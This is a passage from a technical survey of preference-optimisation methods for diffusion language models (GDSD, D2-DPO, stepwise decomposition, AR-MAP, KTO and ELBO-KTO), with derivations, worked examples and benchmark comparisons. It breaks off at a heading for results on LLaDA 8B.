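They avoid the problem by training without any ratio. As in the derivation of DPO, they start from an optimal policy, here the old policy multiplied by exp(ψ × A) and normalised, where A is the advantage and ψ sets the strength of the update. The same relation should hold for the network's predictions from any partly masked version of a response. Apart from a normalising constant, the total log-probability of the masked tokens should therefore change by ψ × A, and the training loss is the squared difference between the actual change and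 this target. With an advantage of −0.5 and ψ at 2, the log-probability should fall by 1. Once it has, the loss stops lowering it, whereas an objective that only lowers the ELBO of a discouraged response can keep doing so without limit.

One version of the method drops the normalising constant. Another removes it by subtracting, at each position, the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. Tang and colleagues compared both versions with Sandwiched Policy Gradient and with ESPO, which uses the ELBO for all responses and comes from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. They used LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, a diffusion model converted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B.

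| Model and task | ESPO | Sandwiched Policy Gradient | GDSD, constant dropped | GDSD, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 86.0 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 81.0 | 69.9 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Dream, Sudoku | 71.8 | – | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 66.8 | – | 67.5 | 83.5 |

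GDSD has the highest score in every row, and its rewards rose more steadily during training. But it replaces the whole objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap. On Countdown with Dream, removing the ELBO ratio adds only 0.7 points, and subtracting the average adds another 16. Subtracting the average keeps the network's output scores from drifting, which is unrelated to the gap, and it lowers the score on three of the four LLaDA tasks.

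The table also makes the case for the upper bound less clear. ESPO does not correct for the gap, yet it beats Sandwiched Policy Gradient on three of the four LLaDA tasks, including by 11 points on Countdown. Some of these scores come from different papers with different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that other design choices can matter more than the gap.

### A preference loss on transition rates

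DPO trains on paired preferences without a likelihood ratio between successive policies, but it still needs the log-likelihood of each response. Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, tried to avoid needing this log-likelihood by describing generation as a continuous-time Markov chain. The state of the chain is a partly masked text, and each jump to a new state fills in a token. A jump can happen at any moment, and its chance depends only on the current state. The rate of a jump is its probability per unit of time. At masking level t, a masked position turns into token v at the rate π(v | x, visible tokens)/t.

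The method, D2-DPO, applies DPO's reward and KL penalty to the whole path from masks to finished text and then splits the path into ever shorter steps. The result is a loss on the rates. For a partly masked response, it compares the policy with the reference model through

D = Σ R_q × log(R / R_ref) + R_ref − R

The sum runs over all possible jumps. R and R_ref are the rates of the two models, and R_q is the rate in a process that always ends at the known response. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β × D for the preferred response − β × D for the rejected one), averaged over random masking levels and maskings.

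With masking, D becomes much simpler. The rates at each masked position add up to 1/t for both models, so the last two terms cancel. R_q is zero for every token except the correct one. This leaves

D = (1/t) × Σ log(π(y_i | x, visible tokens) / π_ref(y_i | x, visible tokens)), summed over the masked positions i

This is the ELBO margin in its masking-level form, estimated from one shared draw, so D2-DPO arrives at the ELBO through a different derivation. The gap enters when Borso and colleagues replace the paths the model would have taken to write the response with random maskings of it. For the two-token response, 80% of the model's own paths reveal the token *a* first, compared with half of the random ones. They also move the average over maskings outside the loss, which biases the loss upwards, as noisy scores do in VRPO.

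The experiment in the paper is very small. The team represented each integer as a string of bits with that many ones followed by zeros, so 3 in eight bits is 11100000. They trained a masked diffusion model to write valid strings, then fine-tuned it on pairs that preferred odd numbers to even ones. The share of odd numbers quickly rose above 0.9. The share of valid strings dipped at first but ended above its starting level. This confirms that the loss can shift a model's output without destroying its structure, but strings this short and regular provide little evidence about the gap in long responses.

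The cost is the same as for VRPO, four passes per pair for each draw.

### One masking level at a time

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition*, do not try to adjust the probability of a whole response. They treat each masking level as a preference problem of its own. Given a partly masked text, the network predicts every masked token separately, and the product of these predictions is the exact probability that it would fill all the masks correctly in one step. Computing it takes one pass. The method then applies the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, to this one-step distribution. As in the derivation of DPO, the solution gives an implicit reward:

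(β/t) × Σ log(π(y_i | x, visible tokens) / π_ref(y_i | x, visible tokens)), summed over the masked positions i

Han and colleagues chose the weighting 1/t to make the loss comparable across levels. With this weighting and a linear masking schedule, the implicit reward is β times the quantity D from D2-DPO.

The method differs from D2-DPO when a prompt has more than two responses or when the responses have numerical rewards. It converts the actual rewards of all responses to a prompt into shares that sum to 1, does the same with the implicit rewards, and trains the policy to bring the implicit shares closer to the actual ones. For example, actual rewards of 0, 1 and 1 give target shares of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. With only a preferred and a rejected response, the loss reduces to the D2-DPO loss.

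Han and colleagues prove that solving the problem at every level also solves the alignment problem for the whole path, but only for a particular path reward. That reward is a sum over steps, and a step's term is larger when the tokens it reveals make highly rewarded completions more likely. In general, this sum is not the reward of the finished text. The network may also be unable to represent the exact solution, because it predicts each position separately and a reward can depend on how words fit together. For example, the ideal one-step distribution would give more probability to both "she sells" and "they sell" than to "she sell" or "they sells", which separate predictions cannot do. Finally, accurate normalisation would require many new completions of each masked text, so the team normalises over the responses in the data instead.

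The method was applied to LLaDA 8B using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Test | LLaDA 8B Instruct | diffu-GRPO | D2-DPO | Stepwise decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
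| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 6.8 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 10.6 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Stepwise decomposition is best on all four measures. Its loss for a pair is the same as D2-DPO's, so the difference between them must have another cause, such as the number of responses per prompt, the training settings or chance.

The team's protein experiments suggest that stepwise decomposition's lead over the pairwise methods comes from more and better-scored data, not from a more accurate likelihood. The task was to design amino-acid sequences that fold into a given structure, and a separate model predicted their stability. With two responses per structure, stepwise decomposition scored 0.529, ahead of D2-DPO at 0.500 but behind VRPO at 0.548. With 25 responses it scored 1.119, and its best result, 1.400, is well ahead of both pairwise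 methods.

Han and colleagues compared their method with VRPO only on biological sequences. In a test on DNA meant to switch on genes in a type of liver cell, stepwise decomposition reached a predicted activity of 6.30, against 4.60 for VRPO and 2.97 for D2-DPO. Each of its training steps took 0.77 seconds, compared with 1.51 for diffu-GRPO and 6.02 for another reinforcement learning method, because it did not have to generate new sequences at each step.

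### Weight changes from an autoregressive model

AR-MAP avoids the ELBO during training by moving the training to a different model. Many recent diffusion language models began as autoregressive ones and kept the same architecture, so each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, first train the autoregressive model with ordinary DPO, which can use exact log-likelihoods. They then subtract its old weights from its new ones and add the difference, multiplied by a scale γ, to the diffusion model:

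new diffusion weights = old diffusion weights + γ × (trained autoregressive weights − original autoregressive weights)

Only experiments can show whether this approach works. DPO makes a rejected response less likely when the autoregressive model writes from left to right, but the same weight changes are not guaranteed to have this effect in a model that fills in masks.

Lin and colleagues found that the conversion to diffusion had changed the weights far more than preference training did, and concluded that γ must be greater than 1 for the preference changes to have enough effect. They tried γ at 1, 3, 5 and so on, measuring how often the combined model gave a higher implicit reward to the preferred response in 4,096 training pairs. When this accuracy fell, they also tried the value one below, then kept the value with the highest accuracy. The implicit reward is computed by masking the responses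 and predicting the masked tokens, so the method still needs an ELBO-like estimate, but uses it to choose γ rather than to set the direction of every training step.

The scale γ has to be right, especially for mathematics. On SDAR-8B, a diffusion model converted from Qwen3 8B, the GSM8K score fell from 90.8 with γ at 2 to 60.4 with γ at 3, but the AlpacaEval win rate kept rising until γ reached 4. When the scale was too large, the model's answers could degenerate into repeated word fragments. In 11 of 12 cases, the search found the best of the values the team tried.

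The comparison with VRPO used eight shared draws, as in LLaDA 1.5. The team trained separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and mathematics. For SDAR-8B the results were:

| Test | Before training | DPO with ELBOs | VRPO | AR-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.29 | 90.43 | 91.60 | 90.79 |
| MATH500 | 72.20 | 72.60 | 73.00 | 74.00 |
| IFEval | 59.35 | 66.27 | 65.55 | 66.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.33 | 50.47 | 55.30 | 55.80 |
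| AlpacaEval, win rate | 31.30 | 59.50 | 68.32 | 72.80 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 41.08 | 61.12 | 68.14 | 73.55 |
| Average | 57.09 | 66.73 | 70.32 | 72.23 |

AR-MAP leads VRPO on five of the six tests and by 1.9 points on average. Most of that lead comes from the two tests scored by an AI judge. On the other four, AR-MAP's advantage averages 0.4 points, and VRPO is better on GSM8K. On Dream 7B, AR-MAP scored 84.6 on Arena-Hard and VRPO scored 81.8.

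The win rates are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers with those of the model before training, and the team counted ties as wins. Under that rule, a model compared with itself should score at least 50% unless the judge favours one position, but the untrained SDAR-8B scored 31.3% and 41.1%. The rule also raises the score of any model whose answers often tie with the baseline's. AR-MAP's average also depends on choosing a different scale for each kind of training. With a single scale for all six tests, its best average would have been 69.2, below VRPO's 70.3.

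In the same table, VRPO averages 3.6 points more than plain DPO with ELBOs, which is some outside evidence that its noise reduction helps. The remaining errors in the ELBO also seem to have done limited harm, because VRPO came within about a point of AR-MAP on every test without a judge, even though AR-MAP learned its preferences from exact likelihoods. However, the transfer between models may lose some of what the autoregressive model learned, so AR-MAP's score is not what VRPO would achieve with a perfect likelihood.

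AR-MAP needs much less compute for training. DPO on the autoregressive model takes four passes per pair, compared with 32 for VRPO with eight draws, and the search adds a few evaluations on the 4,096 pairs. But the developer needs an autoregressive model with matching weights. SDAR, Dream and LLaDA2.0 have one, but LLaDA 8B does not, because its developers trained it from scratch.

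## Learning from single responses marked good or bad

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation) trains on single responses, so it compares each response's score with a reference point, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues took the idea of a reference point from research on how people judge gambles (*KTO*, 2024).

### Gains and losses from a reference point

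Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as their current wealth. With z as the outcome and z0 as the reference point, its value function is

v(z) = (z − z0)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88 for a loss

The values 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from experiments in which people chose between gambles. With them, the formula assigns 57.5 to a gain of $100 and −129.5 to a loss of $100, so a coin toss that risked $100 would have to offer about $250 to be worth taking. People also become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so a second $100 gained adds only 48.4.

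KTO keeps the general shape of this theory but changes most of its parts.

| | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Amount of money | Log ratio of policy to reference model |
| Reference point | For example, current wealth | KL divergence between policy and reference model |
| Curve | Power function, which never levels off | Logistic function, which levels off at both ends |
| Losses against gains | Losses count 2.25 times as much | A weight for each label, equal by default |
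| Probabilities | People misjudge them, especially for rare events | Left out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because its slope grows without limit near the reference point, which made training numerically unstable. They left out the misjudgement of probabilities because a person rating an answer never sees the probabilities of all the other answers the model could have written.

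In prospect theory, loss aversion gives extra weight to any outcome below the reference point. KTO instead sets the weight by label, so a desirable response gets the same weight whether it falls above or below the reference point. By default, the weights for desirable and undesirable responses are equal, so no loss aversion remains. Ethayarajh and colleagues also accept that people almost certainly do not judge text according to a value function for money. Prospect theory therefore explains where KTO's loss function came from, but the quality of that function has to be judged by how the trained models perform.

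### The loss

Let u(x, y) be the log ratio of a response:

u(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The reference point z0 is KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the prompt x, the average of u over responses that the policy itself would write. The value of a response is

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(u(x, y) − z0)) if it is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z0 − u(x, y))) if it is undesirable

and the loss is

loss = average of [λ_y − v(x, y)]

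where λ_y is λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss from being negative. The two weights set how much each kind of example counts, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. A larger β also tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model, as in DPO. The recommended default is 0.1, with values up to 0.5 for models that already perform well.

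In the example about boiling an egg, the answer that gave a time had a log ratio of 2, and the answer about protein had a log ratio of −3. Suppose z0 is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. If the first answer is labelled desirable, its value is σ(0.1) = 0.525 and its loss is 0.475. If the second is labelled undesirable, its value is σ(0.4) = 0.599 and its loss is 0.401. KTO can compute each loss without the other answer.

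### Four cases

With s = σ(β(u − z0)), the gradient for a single example is

−λ_D × β × s(1 − s) × [gradient of log π(y | x)] if desirable

+λ_U × β × s(1 − s) × [gradient of log π(y | x)] if undesirable

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the likelihood of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The factor s(1 − s) determines how strong this effect is. The table shows the factor for log ratios 20 above or below z0, with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1. For comparison, the last column gives the factor for a loss of −log v, which has the same form as DPO's.

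| Label | Log ratio | Loss | Effect on likelihood | KTO's factor | Factor with −log v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 20 above z0 | 0.119 | Raises it | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Desirable | 20 below z0 | 0.881 | Raises it | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| Undesirable | 20 above z0 | 0.881 | Lowers it | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| Undesirable | 20 below z0 | 0.119 | Lowers it | 0.105 | 0.119 |

KTO's factor peaks at 0.25 when the log ratio equals z0 and shrinks with distance in both directions. KTO therefore trains weakly on desirable responses far above z0 and undesirable ones far below it, which need little more training. But it trains just as weakly on responses far on the wrong side of z0.

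Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this. If the policy has made a "desirable" response much less likely, the label may be wrong, and KTO will mostly ignore that example. KTO may also ignore correct labels on difficult examples, so they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

Their tests support the choice of curve, though not conclusively. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several versions of the loss. Replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one lowered the score on GSM8K from 53.5 to 42.5, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 43.2. Using a straight line instead gave 42.0 and 6.1. However, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, got better results than KTO with a logarithmic loss on a public dialogue dataset, using a 1.6-billion-parameter model and a different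 reference point. The best curve may depend on the data and the reference point.

At the start of training, every log ratio is 0 and KTO's factor is 0.25, half of DPO's 0.5. This may partly explain why KTO works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the smaller size of KTO's scores.

### Estimating z0 from mismatched responses

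Computing z0 exactly would require an average over every response the policy could generate, and even sampling a few responses at each step is slow. KTO instead estimates z0 from the responses already in the batch, pairing each with a different prompt. For example, if a batch contains the egg question, a request for a meeting reminder and a request for a book title, each with its response, KTO might pair the egg question with the reminder, the reminder request with the book title, and the book request with the egg answer. If the log ratios of these mismatched pairs are 1.1, −0.4 and 0.5, KTO uses their mean, 0.4, as z0 for all three examples. If the mean is negative, it uses 0, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

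The mismatched pairs need an extra forward pass, which the original pairs would avoid because the program already has their log ratios. But people often picked the original responses for being especially good or bad, so their log ratios tend to be unusually large.

This estimate can differ a great deal from the true value. The KL divergence measures how the policy has changed on responses it tends to write, but the estimate uses responses it would rarely write, such as a meeting reminder in answer to a question about eggs. For responses from any source other than the policy, the average log ratio is positive only if the policy is closer to that source than the reference model is. The policy may well have moved away, for example by learning to avoid undesirable text after any prompt, and the estimate is then too low. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias and argue that human raters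 are biased in a similar way, because they judge an answer against others they have seen recently. This similarity does not show that the bias is harmless in training.

The estimate still seems useful. Fixing z0 at 0 lowered scores in the same tests by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, less than changing the curve did. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend skipping the estimate only if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero anyway.

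Training treats z0 as a constant and passes no gradient through it. The stated reason is stability. The loss on an undesirable response falls when z0 rises, so a gradient through z0 would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model. With z0 held constant, it affects the gradient only through the factor s(1 − s), so KTO has no term that directly pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If training raises z0 and the log ratio of a desirable response by the same amount, the loss on that response stays the same, but nothing in the gradient penalises the rise in z0.

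### When one label is rarer

Users might click thumbs-down ten times as often as thumbs-up. With equal weights, training would then consist mostly of making responses less likely. KTO corrects for this with λ_D and λ_U. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, this means setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The range slightly favours desirable examples because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, a ratio below 1 may work better.

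The recommended range comes from experiments, and the best value depends on the data. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, but 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. With equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples from UltraFeedback, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, even though 1.33 is within the recommended range. Lowering λ_D to 0.5 reduced the score to 30.5. The weights also cannot add information, because setting λ_D to 10 only makes each desirable example count ten times, including any with the wrong label.

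### The offset that depends on the prompt

Without pairs, the unknown term log Z(x) no longer cancels as it does in DPO. For the policy that best trades off reward against drift, the log ratio is

u(x, y) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

so two equally good responses to different prompts can have different log ratios. Suppose β is 1, good answers have a reward of 3 and bad answers a reward of 0. The reference model answers an easy prompt well 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time.

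| Prompt | log Z | Log ratio, good answer | Log ratio, bad answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.90 | 0.10 | −2.90 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 1.07 | 1.93 | −1.07 | 1.00 |

The good answers have the same reward, but their log ratios are 0.10 and 1.93. On the easy prompt, good answers already had 90% of the probability and could gain very little.

An exact z0 for each prompt would solve this problem. It is an average of log ratios for the same prompt, which all contain the same −log Z(x), so that term cancels when KTO subtracts z0. This leaves the difference between the response's reward and the policy's average reward for that prompt, divided by β. In this example, the result is 0.02 for the good answer to the easy prompt and 0.93 for the good answer to the hard one.

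In practice, z0 is estimated as a single number for the whole batch, so the offset returns. If the estimate were 0.54, the average of the two KL divergences, the good answer to the easy prompt would be 0.44 below the reference point and the good answer to the hard prompt 1.39 above it. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that Z is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their criticism applies to this estimate but not to z0 as defined. For their own squared loss, they prove that a constant baseline leads to the optimal policy if every prompt needs the same baseline. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also treats batch-based reference points as a source of bias and changes the loss to reduce it.

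The label alone determines the direction of training on an example, and the offset changes only how much the example counts. With β at 0.1, a response that should be exactly at the reference point keeps almost all of its weight if the error in the offset is 2, but less than half if the error is 20.

### Does KTO have the same optimum as DPO?

In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) address the worry about the offset theoretically. They state that KTO has the same optimal policy as DPO and as reward maximisation with a KL penalty if λ_D and λ_U are both 1 and half of the examples are desirable. Their proof also requires z0 to have the same average for both labels, which holds if desirable and undesirable examples come from the same mix of prompts.

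The proof applies the inverse of σ to each value, which turns v into β(u − z0) for a desirable response and β(z0 − u) for an undesirable one. With equal numbers of each, z0 cancels from the average and leaves

(β/2) × [average u of desirable responses − average u of undesirable responses]

This resembles the difference between log ratios in DPO's loss. Adding log Z(x) to each log ratio gives a reward, up to the factor β, without changing which policy is optimal.

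Feedback from real users will often break these conditions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely arrive in equal numbers, and the recommended correction makes the weights unequal. The two kinds of rating may also come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a model that is good at writing but poor at coding, so most thumbs-up ratings are for writing and most thumbs-down ratings are for code. Training on such data lowers the likelihood of the model's code without showing it better code. To counter this, they give more weight to undesirable examples whose prompts resemble those of the desirable ones, and they estimate the weights with a small classifier.

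Even when all the conditions hold, the proof has a gap. KTO maximises the average of v, but the proof maximises the average of v after applying the inverse of σ, and the two averages can rank policies differently. For example, values of 0.6 and 0.6 have a higher average than 0.99 and 0.1, but after the transformation the averages are 0.41 and 1.20. The transformed objective also has no maximum, because the policy can increase it without limit by making an undesirable response ever less likely.

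An example in the KTO paper shows that the optima can differ. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, and 60% of annotators prefer a. Splitting their judgements into single labels gives equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples for the same prompt, so with both weights at 1 every condition of the theorem holds. If β is 1 and the reference model gives each response a probability of 50%, DPO's optimum assigns 60% to a and 40% to b. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that every KTO update raises the probability of a relative to b, so the probability of a keeps moving towards 100%, in ever smaller steps.

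Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a strength when annotators disagree. If the reference model assigned response a only 30% probability, DPO's optimum would raise it to 39%, and the policy would still usually write the response that most annotators rejected. But the objective behind DPO is designed to balance reward against staying close to the reference model, and KTO's optimum doesn't preserve that balance. It also gives no weight to the minority's preferences, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with many theories of fairness.

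When pairs are split into single responses, KTO's first training step points in the same direction as DPO's, because every log ratio is 0 at the start and so every example has the same factor. Developers usually stop training well before either method reaches its optimum, so this early agreement may matter more in practice than the theorem.

### The two missing quantities

As with DPO, a diffusion language model cannot compute KTO's log ratio exactly with a reasonable amount of computation. The reference point z0 is also difficult to estimate directly, because this would require generating several responses to each prompt and then estimating the likelihood of each under both models. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* calls this "prohibitively expensive".

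Using mismatched pairs avoids generating responses but doubles the scoring. With eight draws per ELBO, each example takes 16 passes for its own response and 16 more for the mismatched one. Noise also makes the estimate of z0 too high on average, because the program replaces negative values with 0. If the true mean log ratio of the mismatched pairs is 0 and its estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, z0 averages 2.0.

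## ELBO-KTO: unpaired training of a diffusion language model

ELBO-KTO trains a diffusion language model on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Vaibhav Jindal and colleagues, most of them at LinkedIn, proposed it in October 2025 in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. The method keeps KTO's curve and label weights but replaces two quantities that take a lot of compute to calculate for a diffusion model. It uses ELBO margins instead of log ratios, and the average margin of the current batch instead of the reference point z0. The new reference point also makes the loss compare responses to different prompts with one another. After training on about 13,500 labelled responses, LLaDA 8B reached an adjusted win rate of 65.9% against its original version.

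### The loss

Let M_i be the estimated ELBO margin of response i in a batch of m responses, and let M_avg be the average of the m margins. The centred margin d_i measures how far a response is on the right side of that average:

d_i = M_i − M_avg if the response is desirable

d_i = M_avg − M_i if it is undesirable

The loss is

loss = average of λ_i × [1 − σ(β × d_i)]

where λ_i is the weight for the response's label. Consider a batch of four responses, with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1. The last column gives KTO's factor s(1 − s), which sets how strongly training acts on each response.

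| Label | ELBO margin | Centred margin | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | +6 | +4 | 0.401 | 0.240 |
| Desirable | +2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Undesirable | +4 | −2 | 0.550 | 0.248 |
| Undesirable | −4 | +6 | 0.354 | 0.229 |
| Average | +2 | | 0.451 | |

Training treats the batch mean and the reference model's ELBOs as constants, so gradients flow only through the policy's ELBOs. A step raises the ELBOs of the two desirable responses and lowers those of the two undesirable ones.

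The batch mean uses margins the program has already computed, so it needs no extra passes through the network. This halves the number of passes compared with KTO's mismatched pairs. KTO avoids using the original responses for its reference point because their log ratios tend to be extreme. Extreme values are less of a concern in a batch with equal numbers of each label, because the high margins of desirable responses and the low margins of undesirable ones partly offset each other.

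Jindal and colleagues also use VRPO's methods for reducing noise. They score every response with the reference model before training and store the maskings so the policy can use the same ones. This way, the two models never have to be in memory together.

### What the batch mean compares

Each response contributes to the mean that the loss subtracts from it. Separating out that contribution gives

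M_i − M_avg = ((m − 1)/m) × (M_i − average margin of the other responses)

In a batch of eight, the centred margin is therefore seven-eighths of the difference between a response's margin and the mean margin of the other seven. In a batch of one, the centred margin is always zero, so the loss stays at half the label's weight and the factor stays at 0.25. Training would still raise or lower the response's ELBO, but at constant strength, even after the policy has learned the response.

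This case could arise by accident. Jindal and colleagues trained with batches of eight responses on eight GPUs, one on each. If each GPU averaged only its own margin, every centred margin would be zero. They call the mean "global", which implies that it covers all eight GPUs. Any other implementation also needs to collect the margins from all GPUs before averaging them.

A batch of two is more revealing. With one desirable response of margin M_D and one undesirable response of margin M_U, the mean is halfway between them and both centred margins are (M_D − M_U)/2. The loss becomes

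loss = 1 − σ(β × (M_D − M_U)/2)

The quantity inside σ is half of DPO's preference score. In DPO, the unknown log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, but here they usually answer different prompts, so log Z(x) remains.

In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, a good answer's reward was 3 higher than a bad answer's, whichever prompts they belonged to, and β was 1. Under the optimal policy, the log ratios of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt differ by 3. If the good answer belongs to the easy prompt and the bad one to the hard prompt, they differ by 1.17. The reverse combination gives a difference of 4.83. The loss would therefore treat the first combination as poorly learned and the second as very well learned, even though the policy is already optimal for both prompts.

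Splitting a paired dataset does not avoid this problem, because the two responses in a pair rarely land in the same batch. The larger of the team's two datasets yields about 122,000 single responses. If these are shuffled into batches of eight, only three or four of the original pairs should end up together across more than 15,000 batches.

For larger batches, a simple approximation holds as long as the centred margins are small. The curve is then almost straight, and with both weights at 1 the loss is roughly

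0.5 − (β/2) × (n_D × n_U/m²) × (average desirable margin − average undesirable margin)

Here n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses in the batch. For the batch of four, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.451. The loss thus measures how far apart the two groups are, and adding the same number to every margin does not change it.

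If the policy's ELBOs fell by 30 for all four responses, the batch mean would fall by 30 too, so the loss would still be 0.451 and the factors would not change. With a reference point fixed at 0, the factors would drop to between 0.03 and 0.08, and training would become three to seven times weaker. Subtracting the mean keeps responses on the steep part of the curve. But the loss also does not show when the desirable responses have become much less likely, or when the policy has drifted far from the reference model. DPO has the same weakness, since its score also depends only on a difference. KTO's original reference point, the KL divergence, at least measures the drift from the reference model.

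There is a theoretical reason to put the reference point between the two groups. Jung and colleagues train the policy as a classifier of good and bad responses, with a logarithmic loss and a reference point δ. For one desirable response with implicit reward a and one undesirable response with implicit reward b, the classifier's loss is the logarithm of

(1 + exp(δ − a)) × (1 + exp(b − δ)) = 1 + exp(b − a) + exp(δ − a) + exp(b − δ)

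The logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is DPO's loss for the pair. The other two terms are always positive, so the classifier's loss is an upper bound on DPO's. The sum of these other two terms is smallest when δ is (a + b)/2.

In a batch with equal numbers of each label, the batch mean is halfway between the two group averages. In an unbalanced batch, it is closer to the larger group's average. With seven undesirable margins of −4 and one desirable margin of +4, the batch mean is −3, while the halfway point is 0. Jung and colleagues average each group separately, take the mean of the two averages, and smooth it over successive batches. Their proof concerns a different curve from KTO's, but it suggests that the halfway point may be the better choice when one label is rare.

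### Bounds on the noise

The margins in the loss are estimates from a few random maskings. Jindal and colleagues show that the effect of this noise on the loss depends on a single quantity:

Ψ = ((m − 1)/m) × (v − c)

Here v is the variance of one response's estimated margin over the random draws, and c is the covariance between the estimates for two responses in the same batch. Ψ is the variance of a centred margin. With λ_max as the larger of the two label weights, the bounds are

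|average estimated loss − exact loss| ≤ λ_max × (β/4) × √Ψ

variance of the estimated loss ≤ (λ_max × β/4)² × Ψ

The curve's steepest slope is β/4, so an error of e in a centred margin changes that response's loss by at most λ_max × (β/4) × |e|.

Suppose a batch of eight has β at 0.1, weights of 1 and independent draws for each response, so c is zero. If the estimated margins have a standard deviation of 5, v is 25 and Ψ is 21.9. The bias and the standard deviation of the loss are then each at most 0.117. Both bounds are loose, though they are large relative to an untrained policy's loss of 0.5. The bias bound does not account for positive and negative errors mostly cancelling. A bound based on the curvature of σ, λ_max × β² × Ψ/(12√3), gives only 0.011. The standard deviation bound allows for all eight errors being in the same direction. With independent draws and equal numbers of each label,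 the actual variance would be about a seventh of the variance that bound allows.

As with VRPO, the bounds for the gradient add a second term for the noise in the gradient itself.

In these bounds, the "exact loss" is the loss that exact ELBOs and their batch mean would give. The bounds therefore do not cover the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, which is most troublesome for undesirable responses. They also do not cover the difference between the batch mean and the KL divergence it replaces.

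DPO's loss has no upper limit, and on LLaDA 8B, noise from separate draws raised it into the tens. In ELBO-KTO, each response's loss stays between 0 and its label weight, but noise pushes centred margins far from zero, where the factor is tiny. Zhu and colleagues' measurements imply that, with eight draws, an estimated margin has a standard deviation of about 117 if the policy and the reference model use separate draws and about 3.5 if they share them. With β at 0.1, the average factor for a response whose true centred margin is zero would be about 0.03 with separate draws and 0.24 with shared ones. With separate draws, most responses in a batch would therefore have almost no effect on the step, and chance would determine which ones did.

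The team also proves that the batch mean is the best constant reference point (one value applied to the whole batch). Using another value b instead would increase the variance of the centred margins by the variance of b − M_avg, which cannot be negative.

This result gives only limited support for using the mean as the reference point. The mean plus 1,000 is equally good by this criterion, because adding a constant does not change a variance, yet that reference point would put every response on the flat part of the curve and stop training. The mean becomes the only optimum if the reference point must also equal the true batch mean on average, but that requirement assumes the choice it is meant to justify. The proof also does not cover reference points that vary by prompt, the only kind that could remove log Z(x).

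The reduction in noise is also small. With independent draws, the variance is v when the reference point is fixed at zero and 0.875v when it is the mean of a batch of eight. Jindal and colleagues call the batch mean a control variate, a quantity subtracted from an estimate to reduce its noise without changing its average. A baseline in REINFORCE works this way because it is subtracted from a reward that multiplies the gradient. ELBO-KTO subtracts the batch mean inside a nonlinear function, so the subtraction also changes how much each response counts.

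Using the same random draws for the whole batch would increase c and so reduce Ψ further, but the team left this for future work. The effect on the gradient is harder to predict, because errors shared by two desirable responses would add up, while errors shared by a desirable and an undesirable response would partly cancel.

### Results on LLaDA 8B

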